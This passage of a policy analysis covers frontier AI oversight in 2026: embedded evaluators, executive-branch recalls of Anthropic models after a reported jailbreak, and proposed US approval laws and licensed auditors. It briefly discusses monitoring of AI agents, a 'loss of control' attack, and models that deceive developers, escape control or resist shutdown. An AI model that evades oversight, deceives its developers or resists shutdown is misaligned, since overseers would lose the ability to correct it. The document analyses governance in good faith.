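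McCandlish defended the removals in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster. He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder for others to check. His reason is serious, but it would not prevent Anthropic from showing the evidence to a government body that can keep secrets.

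### Supervision without penalties

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that such monitoring does not work without that threat.

Karpf also doubts that the evaluators can stay independent. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who works beside its employees, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If evaluators are paid as much as the employees, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company's fraud came to light. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that there are too few evaluators. "Six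 people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*), noting that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

Parts of this objection fit some evaluators better than others. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, though it accepts free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The comparison with Arthur Andersen seems to fit Accenture better, because Anthropic pays it and does business with it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols that include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could slow the movement of staff between the company and its evaluators. None of this answers Karpf's main point, about what happens when an evaluator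 finds something bad and the company ignores it.

One reply is that the evaluator can publish its findings, and the company will then lose customers, recruits and investors. Reputation does put some pressure on companies. METR's criticism, for example, reached newspapers around the world just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. But customers are more likely to punish a company when its product fails them than when it endangers someone else, and they may never learn of the danger if the company removed the passage containing the evidence.

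Liability lets victims and governments impose a cost on companies. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An embedded evaluator's report could become evidence in a case like this, which would make the report expensive to ignore. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI law. But most lawsuits come after the harm, and the fear of paying damages cannot fully restrain a company that may cause more harm than it can pay for.

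Regulators can also enforce a company's public promises. The FTC can act against a business that deceives its customers, and Karpf cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's view that the agency could be much more aggressive with AI companies. If a company advertises that outsiders inspect all its models and then hides one, the FTC can point to a specific false claim. A promise of "employee-like access" is much vaguer, so it would be harder to enforce. Enforcement may also lead companies to promise less, or to change a promise before it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

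By the end of November, Amodei had written in his second essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as "a complete solution", and he had asked for legislation as well as liability. Karpf's claim in September that Amodei wanted the public to trust the industry to regulate itself was therefore no longer fair. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had already told Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions". The companies and Karpf therefore agree that voluntary supervision is not enough, but they disagree about who should design the law, because Karpf thinks Amodei supports only rules that would give Anthropic an advantage over its rivals.

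### Dividing release from use

Wang's *Final Authority in AI Governance* proposes splitting the decision. Developers would keep strong authority over whether to release a model and whether to give it dangerous tools, because they see new dangers first. The organisation that uses the model would have the final say over particular actions.

Suppose a hospital's AI agent wants to send a patient's file to an outside laboratory. The developer can train the model to refuse obviously harmful requests, but it does not know whether the hospital has approved this laboratory, whether the patient agreed or whose signature the transfer needs. The hospital knows all this and will have to answer for a mistake. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, describes letting the developer decide as "authority without consequence", because the results would fall on others. The paper also finds that official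 guidance in the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada mostly spreads responsibility among developers and users instead of giving developers final authority.

The division works well for ordinary business decisions, and it addresses a real complaint. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology executives were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Wang also promotes a particular system for recording such approvals, but the argument does not depend on it.

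The argument justifies the developer's authority less well. If authority should go to those who bear the consequences, a developer has a poor claim to decide on a release whose worst effects would fall on strangers. Wang gives developers that power because they can see the danger, but seeing a danger first creates a duty to warn others, which is different from a right to decide how much of it they should accept. The hospital's claim has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because the patient also bears the consequences of a lost file.

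Some actions also do not fit the division neatly. When a security firm asks a model to attack a network, the firm knows whether the owner has given permission, but the developer usually does not. If the firm lies about having permission, a third party suffers. A developer that leaves every such decision to its customers is in effect releasing the capability without a safeguard.

### Which decisions stay with people

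Leaving a decision to a company has so far meant leaving it to people who work there. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research call the gradual transfer of a developer's work to its own AI agents a "handoff". The agents first take over carrying out research, then reviewing one another's work, and finally making the decisions. In November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's systems, but people still made the important decisions about whether to go ahead with a training run or a release. METR also found that human researchers remained in control at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

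A person can still have the authority to approve a model's release after losing the ability to judge the model independently. Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. If one incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed human attention, reviewing them at that rate would take 100 weeks, though reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency. AI agents also filter and summarise the results of safety tests. An executive who approves a release from such a summary knows the model only as well as the agents describe it, which weakens the claim that the company knows its model best.

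The report therefore proposes that each company publish a list of decisions it will never delegate to AI. The list might include starting a large training run, deploying a model inside the company or shutting one down. Companies would also disclose every case where an AI agent made one of these decisions anyway.

A company could test whether the people on the list are really deciding by planting faulty proposals among the genuine ones, much as American airport authorities project images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. If it planted 20 seriously flawed release proposals over a year and the responsible executives approved 15 of them, their signatures would be close to a formality. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government standards centre to develop these measures, and outsiders to verify what companies report. Apollo Research does assessments of this kind and so stands to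 gain from their proposal, but a company could test its executives without hiring anyone.

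## Government control by executive discretion

A government, unlike an embedded evaluator, can force a company to act on the government's findings. It also has a better claim than a company to represent the people a release puts at risk, because they can vote it out whether or not they buy the product. Its intelligence agencies know more than any developer about the states and criminals who would want a hacking model.

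These are good reasons to give governments authority over releases, but weaker reasons to let officials decide each case without published rules. Voters cannot hold a president to account for decisions he keeps secret. Knowing about the attackers helps officials choose a sensible threshold, but they can usually publish it without revealing their sources. Officials can also enforce a vindictive decision as effectively as a fair one.

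The US government began to intervene in releases in the spring of 2026, before it had published any rules for doing so.

### The dispute over Mythos

The government was already in conflict with Anthropic, the first company it dealt with. According to The Star, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its software without conditions. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers unsafe to rely on, and the two sides went to court. Even so, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that the White House was discussing using Mythos Preview inside the federal government.

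Two weeks later, Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* quoted an administration official who confirmed that the White House opposed wider access. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected over security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. If Anthropic was short of computing power, each new partner would have left less for the others and for the government, which also wanted to use the model. No published rule determined how many partners a company could have or how it should choose them.

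### What the executive order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

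1. A developer can ask whether its model is covered.
2. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model.
3. It can work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30-day limit covers only the period before release to partners. If a developer hands over a model on 1 March, its partners might get it on 31 March, but the order sets no date by which everyone else may have it. This period of restricted access matters most to customers who are not on the list.

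In the order, the White House also formally denies that it approves releases, stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. As De Mooy explains, a president cannot create such a requirement by executive order unless Congress has already granted the power. Under another clause, the order gives no one rights they can enforce against the government, so a developer that had heard nothing after 30 days could not use the order to make officials keep to the limit.

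One passage comes close to a public criterion for access. Under it, officials are to help bodies such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Another passage sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate how software flaws are found and fixes distributed.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model. The voluntary scheme could miss dangers if a major developer declined to take part or if 30 days were too short to find them. It would also gather sensitive details of many companies' models on government computers, which would make those computers a target.

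### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after the order. Several people quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the government had told the company that the release would be the first test case. But officials had until August to design the framework, so Anthropic could not have known what it had to do to pass.

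On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for the company. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

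Export controls usually apply to goods such as chips. A legal analysis on Mondaq calls the directive the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. It compares the directive to an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one exporter that a particular product needs a licence. Officials can send such a letter without writing an industry-wide rule.

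Some accounts of the episode give its length as 18 days, counting from the start of the controls on 12 June to their end on 30 June, while others give 19 days because customers didn't regain access to Fable until 1 July. A few US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, after the government approved them.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. Administration officials told Fox Business that the method gave access to Mythos's full hacking ability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller result, in which Fable pointed out some software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and lists eight, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, that could write the same demonstration.

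The officials had good reason to act within hours if they were right, but if Anthropic was right, the recall withheld nothing that an attacker couldn't get from a weaker model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in its own account, but it named the models it had tested, so an independent expert with Amazon's report could check the claim. The directive gave outsiders nothing comparable to check. It did not even make clear whether the government was comparing Fable with other available models or with a world in which nobody had such help.

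A senior official told Fox Business that another reason was Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. A person close to the company replied that it had never refused to fix anything, and that the first call had contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes. Whoever is right, a developer's attitude is a poor criterion for a recall because it doesn't change how dangerous the model is, though it may indicate how quickly the developer will repair a fault.

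Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would interrupt harmless programming work more often. It also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a large allocation of computing power. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order that explicitly did not authorise any mandatory approval system.

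The episode led Anthropic to begin drafting a clearer criterion, a scale of jailbreak severity, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first factor. Such a scale would give officials a public standard for when to act, although companies that sell models would have written it.

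### GPT-5.6 and the approved users

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that while Fable was offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, and for about two weeks only a small set of approved customers could use the model. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in the same month the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did.

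By mid-July the government was reportedly choosing users itself. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) relays a CNBC report that companies needed government approval for the partner lists of Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation "voluntary", but CNBC's two unnamed sources disputed this. Under the executive order, developers and officials were supposed to choose partners together.

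A government request can be hard to refuse even without a law behind it. Suppose a two-week staged release costs a developer $5 million a day in lost sales, or $70 million, while an 18-day shutdown would cost $10 million a day, or $180 million. If the developer thinks refusing carries a 50% chance of a shutdown, refusing costs $90 million on average, so agreeing is cheaper. De Mooy suspects that companies have made a similar calculation.

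Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has since made the threat more explicit. According to the Cato Institute, he said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". The institute suggests this could be "jawboning", in which officials use threats to get what they have no clear power to order. The threat works partly because a company that does not know what counts as cooperation has a reason to agree to everything.

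### The framework and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration finished its framework at the start of August, but the official who confirmed this would not describe the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the public only its general purpose. De Mooy reports that the White House then said it would keep the framework secret, and that the administration had reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, to stop publishing its assessments. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

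On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names the other leaders as Michael, the FTC's Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff.

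The Force is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and the government's role. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the Force will examine how companies report incidents and how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

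Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration is not presenting the Force as a regulator. Regulating would also fit awkwardly with the Force's task, since Trump told it to keep America in the lead, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". An official with that job has a reason to release an American model early and to restrict foreigners' use of it, regardless of the test results.

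On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force, which iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* links to the Force, met the companies that had signed the White House accord. They agreed that each company would have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. The government set itself no deadline for publishing its framework or the criteria for its list of users.

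### The government's defence

The best argument for discretion in June 2026 was that Congress had passed no law on the release of frontier models. If the government had waited for one, the only protection against a faulty safeguard would have been the developer's own judgement. There was also no time for public hearings once officials believed that Fable's safeguards had failed.

Urgency is a better reason for a quick first decision than for months of secrecy. Once Fable was offline, the two sides had time to meet daily and study the evidence, so officials could have published a summary of their reasons within a week or two. The emergency also does not explain why the government still had no public criteria in the autumn.

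Another reason for secrecy is that if the government published its test questions, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But the NSA could announce that it tests whether a model can break into a defended network without human help, and keep the test network secret, much as the government did with its export rules for encryption.

Officials also need flexibility, because a definition of dangerous hacking ability can become outdated within months. Weaker models soon gain abilities that only the strongest had before, and a fixed law might keep restricting those models. An agency can adapt by revising a published threshold every quarter. This requires the power to change the rule for everyone, but not the power to treat two similar companies differently without explanation.

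### Publicity, reasons, time limits and appeal

None of the 2026 interventions would do well by the standards that Daniels or De Mooy proposed.

| Intervention | Public criterion | Reasons given | Time limit | Way to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition to wider Mythos access | None | Security and computing power, through an unnamed official | None announced | None announced |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None for frontier models | National security, without details | None announced; lasted 18 days | A lawsuit |
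| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None | Security concerns, according to press reports | None announced; lasted about two weeks | None announced |
| Choice of approved users | None published | None published | None announced | None announced |

An unexplained delay of two weeks is a nuisance for most customers, and the government could defend it as a precaution. The approved list is a more serious failure because it has no announced end, so its effects could build up. Suppose a bank on the list uses a restricted model to repair its systems for six months while a smaller competitor waits. The competitor loses customers who want the safer bank, and it will not regain them if the government explains its decision at the end of the year.

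The export controls had no time limit, which hurt people who had no part in the dispute. Anthropic's customers lost Fable without warning, and nobody could tell them what would restore it. De Mooy notes that universities, banks and health systems now depend on suppliers whose services a government can shut off. A hospital can prepare for a two-week interruption by keeping an older model ready. An interruption that might last an afternoon or a year is harder to plan for, so a cautious hospital may avoid the best models altogether.

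Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued over the directive, according to Mondaq. The Cato Institute therefore goes too far when it argues that companies cannot turn to the courts because the government does not have to publish its reasoning. Anthropic chose to cooperate instead of suing. A court can rarely complete a case within 18 days, and a developer that wins may need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. An appeal to a separate body that had to rule within, say, five days would have helped Anthropic more than the right to sue. The hospitals and security firms that lost access would also need a way to be heard there.

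### Favouritism and free speech

Without criteria, outsiders cannot distinguish a fair decision from a favour or a punishment. The government asked OpenAI to slow its release, but issued Anthropic an order that shut its models down. The difference may reflect the danger, since the government believed Fable's safeguards had already failed. It may also reflect the quarrel over military use. There is no proof that officials acted out of spite, and they lifted the controls after Anthropic improved its filter. But a published rule would have let them show that they would have treated any other company the same way.

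Three days after signing the executive order, Trump issued a memorandum on making the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that both buys models and controls their release can use that control to get better terms on its purchases. De Mooy calls the approved list an industrial policy without accountability, and expects that researchers, small firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place on it.

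The free-speech objection would apply even if officials were impartial. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government interference, and American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", which blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and face prompt review by a judge. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export licences for encryption software on similar grounds. An appeals court agreed with him in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules.

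The Cato Institute argues that developing and using AI involves many kinds of protected expression, and that no statute limits government control to the riskiest uses. A president could call a model dangerous when his real objection is that it is "too woke". This worry has some basis, because the FTC intends to treat ideological bias in AI as a deceptive practice in some cases, and its chairman now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force.

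How far the First Amendment protects an AI model is uncertain. A working exploit is more like a tool than an opinion, so a rule that restricted only exploits would probably be easier to defend in court. The executive order is fairly narrow because the NSA designates models by their hacking ability. The export controls were much broader. They barred every foreign national from using Fable at all, so a French student in Boston who used it to edit essays lost access along with any hacker. Restricting only the capability that worried officials would not have affected the student, and would have been harder to use against a company for its politics.

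## Approval laws, licensed auditors and standards bodies

In an approval regime, a company may not release a product until a designated body permits it. American makers of medicines and aircraft work under such regimes. Executive Order 14409 explicitly did not create one for AI, but members of Congress have since proposed several kinds of control. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to take a general-purpose model off the market. If its drafters include them, a law can provide things the American interventions of 2026 lacked, such as a public criterion, a deadline and a route of appeal.

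### One model, step by step

Under the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, a developer whose model can break into company networks would have to submit the model to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. MeriTalk describes the main steps.

The Commerce Department would decide by regulation which models need a review. A substantial modification would trigger another review, so the regulation would also have to define "substantial". Too narrow a definition would let a developer submit a weak version and strengthen it afterwards, while too broad a definition would require a developer to get permission to repair a faulty filter.

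The developer would give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. Reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would have until 31 March, or 30 April if they used the one 30-day extension the bill allows.

The reviewers might find nothing, or they might recommend a filter that stops ordinary customers from getting working exploits. The developer would generally have to carry out their recommendations before release. If the government had not finished its review by the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

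The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), another U.S. House bill, gives more attention to appeal and recall. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July. It would let a developer release a model without prior approval, provided the developer published its risk assessment by the time the model went on sale. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the model if it later presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

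Suppose the model's safeguards fail in June. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. Unless the danger was too urgent, the Secretary would first have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the department would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary would have to publish a final order with written findings. That order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making new findings.

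This is much better than the letter that took Fable 5 offline. An order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and it could restrict particular users or uses, so the Secretary could block the hacking skill while letting the French student keep using the model to edit her essays. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk except through such an order. An official might still avoid this requirement by citing a lesser danger.

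The appeal is weaker than the rest. The Secretary who issued the order would also choose the hearing officer. No court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. Fable's 18-day withdrawal would have ended before a judge could hear the case. Customers who lost access to the model would have no right to a hearing.

An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped them break it. But it could not recall weights that had already been published, so for an open-weight model only a review before release would help.

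### When the deadline passes

A reviewer can approve a dangerous model or refuse a safe one. The default rule determines which mistake happens when nobody decides in time.

Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *A* the loss from wrongly approving it and *R* the loss from wrongly refusing it. The average loss is *pA* from approving the model and (1 − *p*)*R* from refusing it, so refusing is better when *p* is above *R*/(*A* + *R*).

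Suppose that holding back a safe model for 60 days costs society $0.5 billion in lost benefits. Suppose also that a dangerous model does $2 billion of damage before the developer switches it off, or $50 billion if its weights have been published.

| | Model on the developer's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong approval | $2 billion | $50 billion |
| Hold back for 60 days if the chance of danger is above | 20% | 1% |
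| Hold back for two years if the chance of danger is above | 75% | 11% |

The last row assumes that two years of delay cost $6 billion, about 12 times as much as 60 days. With these numbers, someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of danger should let the hosted model go ahead when time runs out but keep the weights closed. The American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, applies the same default to both.

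Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new medicine if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days, or 180 if the agency extended the period. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the drug off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. By the time the company gave up, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962 Congress reversed this default, and new medicines have needed explicit approval ever since.

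A good argument against the stricter default is that officials tend to be too cautious, and a rule that lets them delay indefinitely makes this worse. They are cautious because when they approve a product that kills people, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, while hardly anyone knows who would have been saved by a product they refused. The rule would also let a hostile administration punish a company by never deciding on its application.

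Release by default has the opposite weakness, because models can go out unreviewed when the reviewing agency is short of staff. Suppose the NSA can review four models at a time and each review takes 60 days, so it finishes about 24 a year. If developers submit 40 new models and major updates in a year, about 16 go out without a completed review, and those may not be the safest of the 40. A developer that expects this has little reason to answer reviewers' questions quickly.

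If the agency missed its deadline, a better law would let the developer take only steps it could undo. The developer could offer the model on its own servers with its safeguards on, but it could not publish the weights or lift the cyber filters without a decision from the agency. The agency would have to report each missed deadline to Congress, and the developer could ask a court to set a date for the decision.

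### Seven designs compared

Most of the current designs give a government power over a model without making the developer wait for permission.

| Design and status | Trigger | Evidence | Time limit and default | Possible decisions and recall | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework: company proposal, June 2026 | Over 10²⁵ training operations, and over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Developer's reports and an independent review | No waiting period; release goes ahead | Fines, bans on further releases, limits on models already in use | Fast court review, or the agency must sue |
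| American AI Security Act: House bill, November 2026 | Covered models, before release and after substantial changes | NSA review and the developer's records | 30 days plus 30; release allowed if the government is late | Release once the developer follows recommendations; recall power not reported | Not reported |
| FRONTIER Act: House bill, July 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties for the biggest spenders | Developer's reports; licensed verifiers for the largest companies | No waiting period; release goes ahead | Suspension or restriction for 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Department hearing, then federal court |
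| Senate plan: unpublished draft, September 2026 | The most advanced models | Safety tests, with the tester in dispute | Not reported | Blocked release | Federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act: House bill, July 2026 | Certain catastrophic incidents | Not reported | Acts after an incident | Shutdown or restriction | Not reported |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: bill in both houses, September 2026 | Specified dangerous abilities | Not reported | Release forbidden | Ban on superintelligence; pause in advanced development until a new agency exists | Not reported |
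| EU AI Act: law, with Commission powers since August 2026 | Systemic-risk models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Documents and the Commission's own evaluations | No waiting period; release goes ahead | Required safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | EU courts |

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would let a developer release a model and have an agency act on violations afterwards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the proposal to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the FAA's rules are stricter, because a new type of airliner may not carry passengers until the FAA has certified it.

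The agency could act on four grounds: missing reports, an unqualified or biased evaluator, an evaluator without enough time or access, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk despite the safeguards. One possible protection against abuse in the framework is to bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. This would stop an official from inventing a danger to punish a company, but it would also keep the agency from acting if its own scientists found a danger that the developer and the evaluator had missed. Quick court review of the agency's evidence seems a better protection.

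The EU already has the power that American legislators are debating. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 10²⁵ threshold, but does not need a licence. The Commission can demand documents, and it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

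By comparison, the FRONTIER Act's ordinary fines are capped at $1 million per violation per day. A company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day and could treat such a fine as a small expense. Disobeying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to 10 years. An earlier Senate bill from 2025, reproduced on Congress.wiki, would have forbidden anyone to deploy an advanced system without giving the government the information it asked for, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Because that amount is a minimum, a judge could set a higher fine when the profit from breaking the law is larger.

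The AI Kill Switch Act followed the attack on Hugging Face. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Companies would have to keep a working way to switch their systems off, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after certain catastrophic incidents. The bill could limit the damage from an escaped swarm of agents, but it sets no condition for releasing a model.

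Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's ban has the simplest default, which is refusal, but it is difficult to define which systems it should cover. Their bill defines superintelligence by criteria that include a system's ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban would cover models that companies already use. If a model had to meet all of them, a very dangerous one could escape the ban because it shuts down when asked.

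The Senate draft is the hardest to judge because its negotiators had published no text by mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block models it judged unsafe. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

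Publishing a draft lets outsiders find its gaps. When Obernolte and Trahan released an early version of their plan in June, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the plan's definition of a safety incident left out models that deceive their developers to escape control. The definition in the version they introduced in July included such models.

### What the new Congress may do

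None of the American bills had become law by early December, and any that have not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) summarises a 2024 bill that would have created an AI Safety Review Office and prohibited the deployment of risky models. That bill has already lapsed.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models. It cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Donald Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, so a strict approval law would require many Republican votes.

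The FRONTIER Act seems more likely to pass than a ban because it has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Ted Lieu plans to push the Kill Switch Act again. Ro Khanna reportedly wants to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a testing process under the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Crowell & Moring thought a law on chip exports was possible in the last weeks of the old Congress.

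Gottheimer said in November that he would measure success by getting a good bill through the House and working with senators to pass it. He wants to start with national security and critical infrastructure, where the two parties are closest to agreement. A law limited to those subjects might cover hacking and weapons while leaving other uses to the states.

### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the assessor

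A government agency can delegate testing to private assessors, which it licenses and developers hire. Amodei calls this a "regulatory markets" approach.

The FRONTIER Act would use two kinds of assessor. Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the previous three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion would also need a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their frameworks are good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months and tell the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

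| Assessor | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, under the American AI Security Act | Congress, by law | Taxpayers | Congress, by changing the law |
| Yearly auditor, under the FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer, but not according to the result | The developer |
| Licensed verifier, under the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from organisations the Commerce Department has licensed | Presumably the developer | The department, by revoking the licence; the developer, by hiring another |
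| Evaluator, under Anthropic's framework | The developer; possibly random assignment in high-stakes cases | Possibly government or a common industry fund | An agency, if it licenses evaluators |
| The Commission's experts, under the EU AI Act | The Commission | The EU | The Commission |

The bill forbids tying the yearly auditor's pay to its findings, but leaves equivalent rules for verifiers to later regulations. Unless those regulations prevent it, a developer could replace a strict verifier with a lenient one. Suppose four of five licensed verifiers would find a developer's safeguards inadequate. The developer could hire the fifth if it chose its own verifier, but random assignment would give it the fifth only 20% of the time.

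Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill for creating a competitive market. Competition could reward the verifier with the best tests if buyers want good tests, but the buyers are developers, who want to pass.

The department could revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had ignored it. This gives verifiers an incentive to be careful, but disasters are rare. A careless verifier that approves models with a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. The department would therefore need to check verifiers' work without waiting for a disaster, and the bill lets the department order extra assessments.

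Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless a victim could prove that a verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, no small organisation could afford to take on the work. But the immunity removes a reason to be careful, and it leaves most victims with a claim only against the developer.

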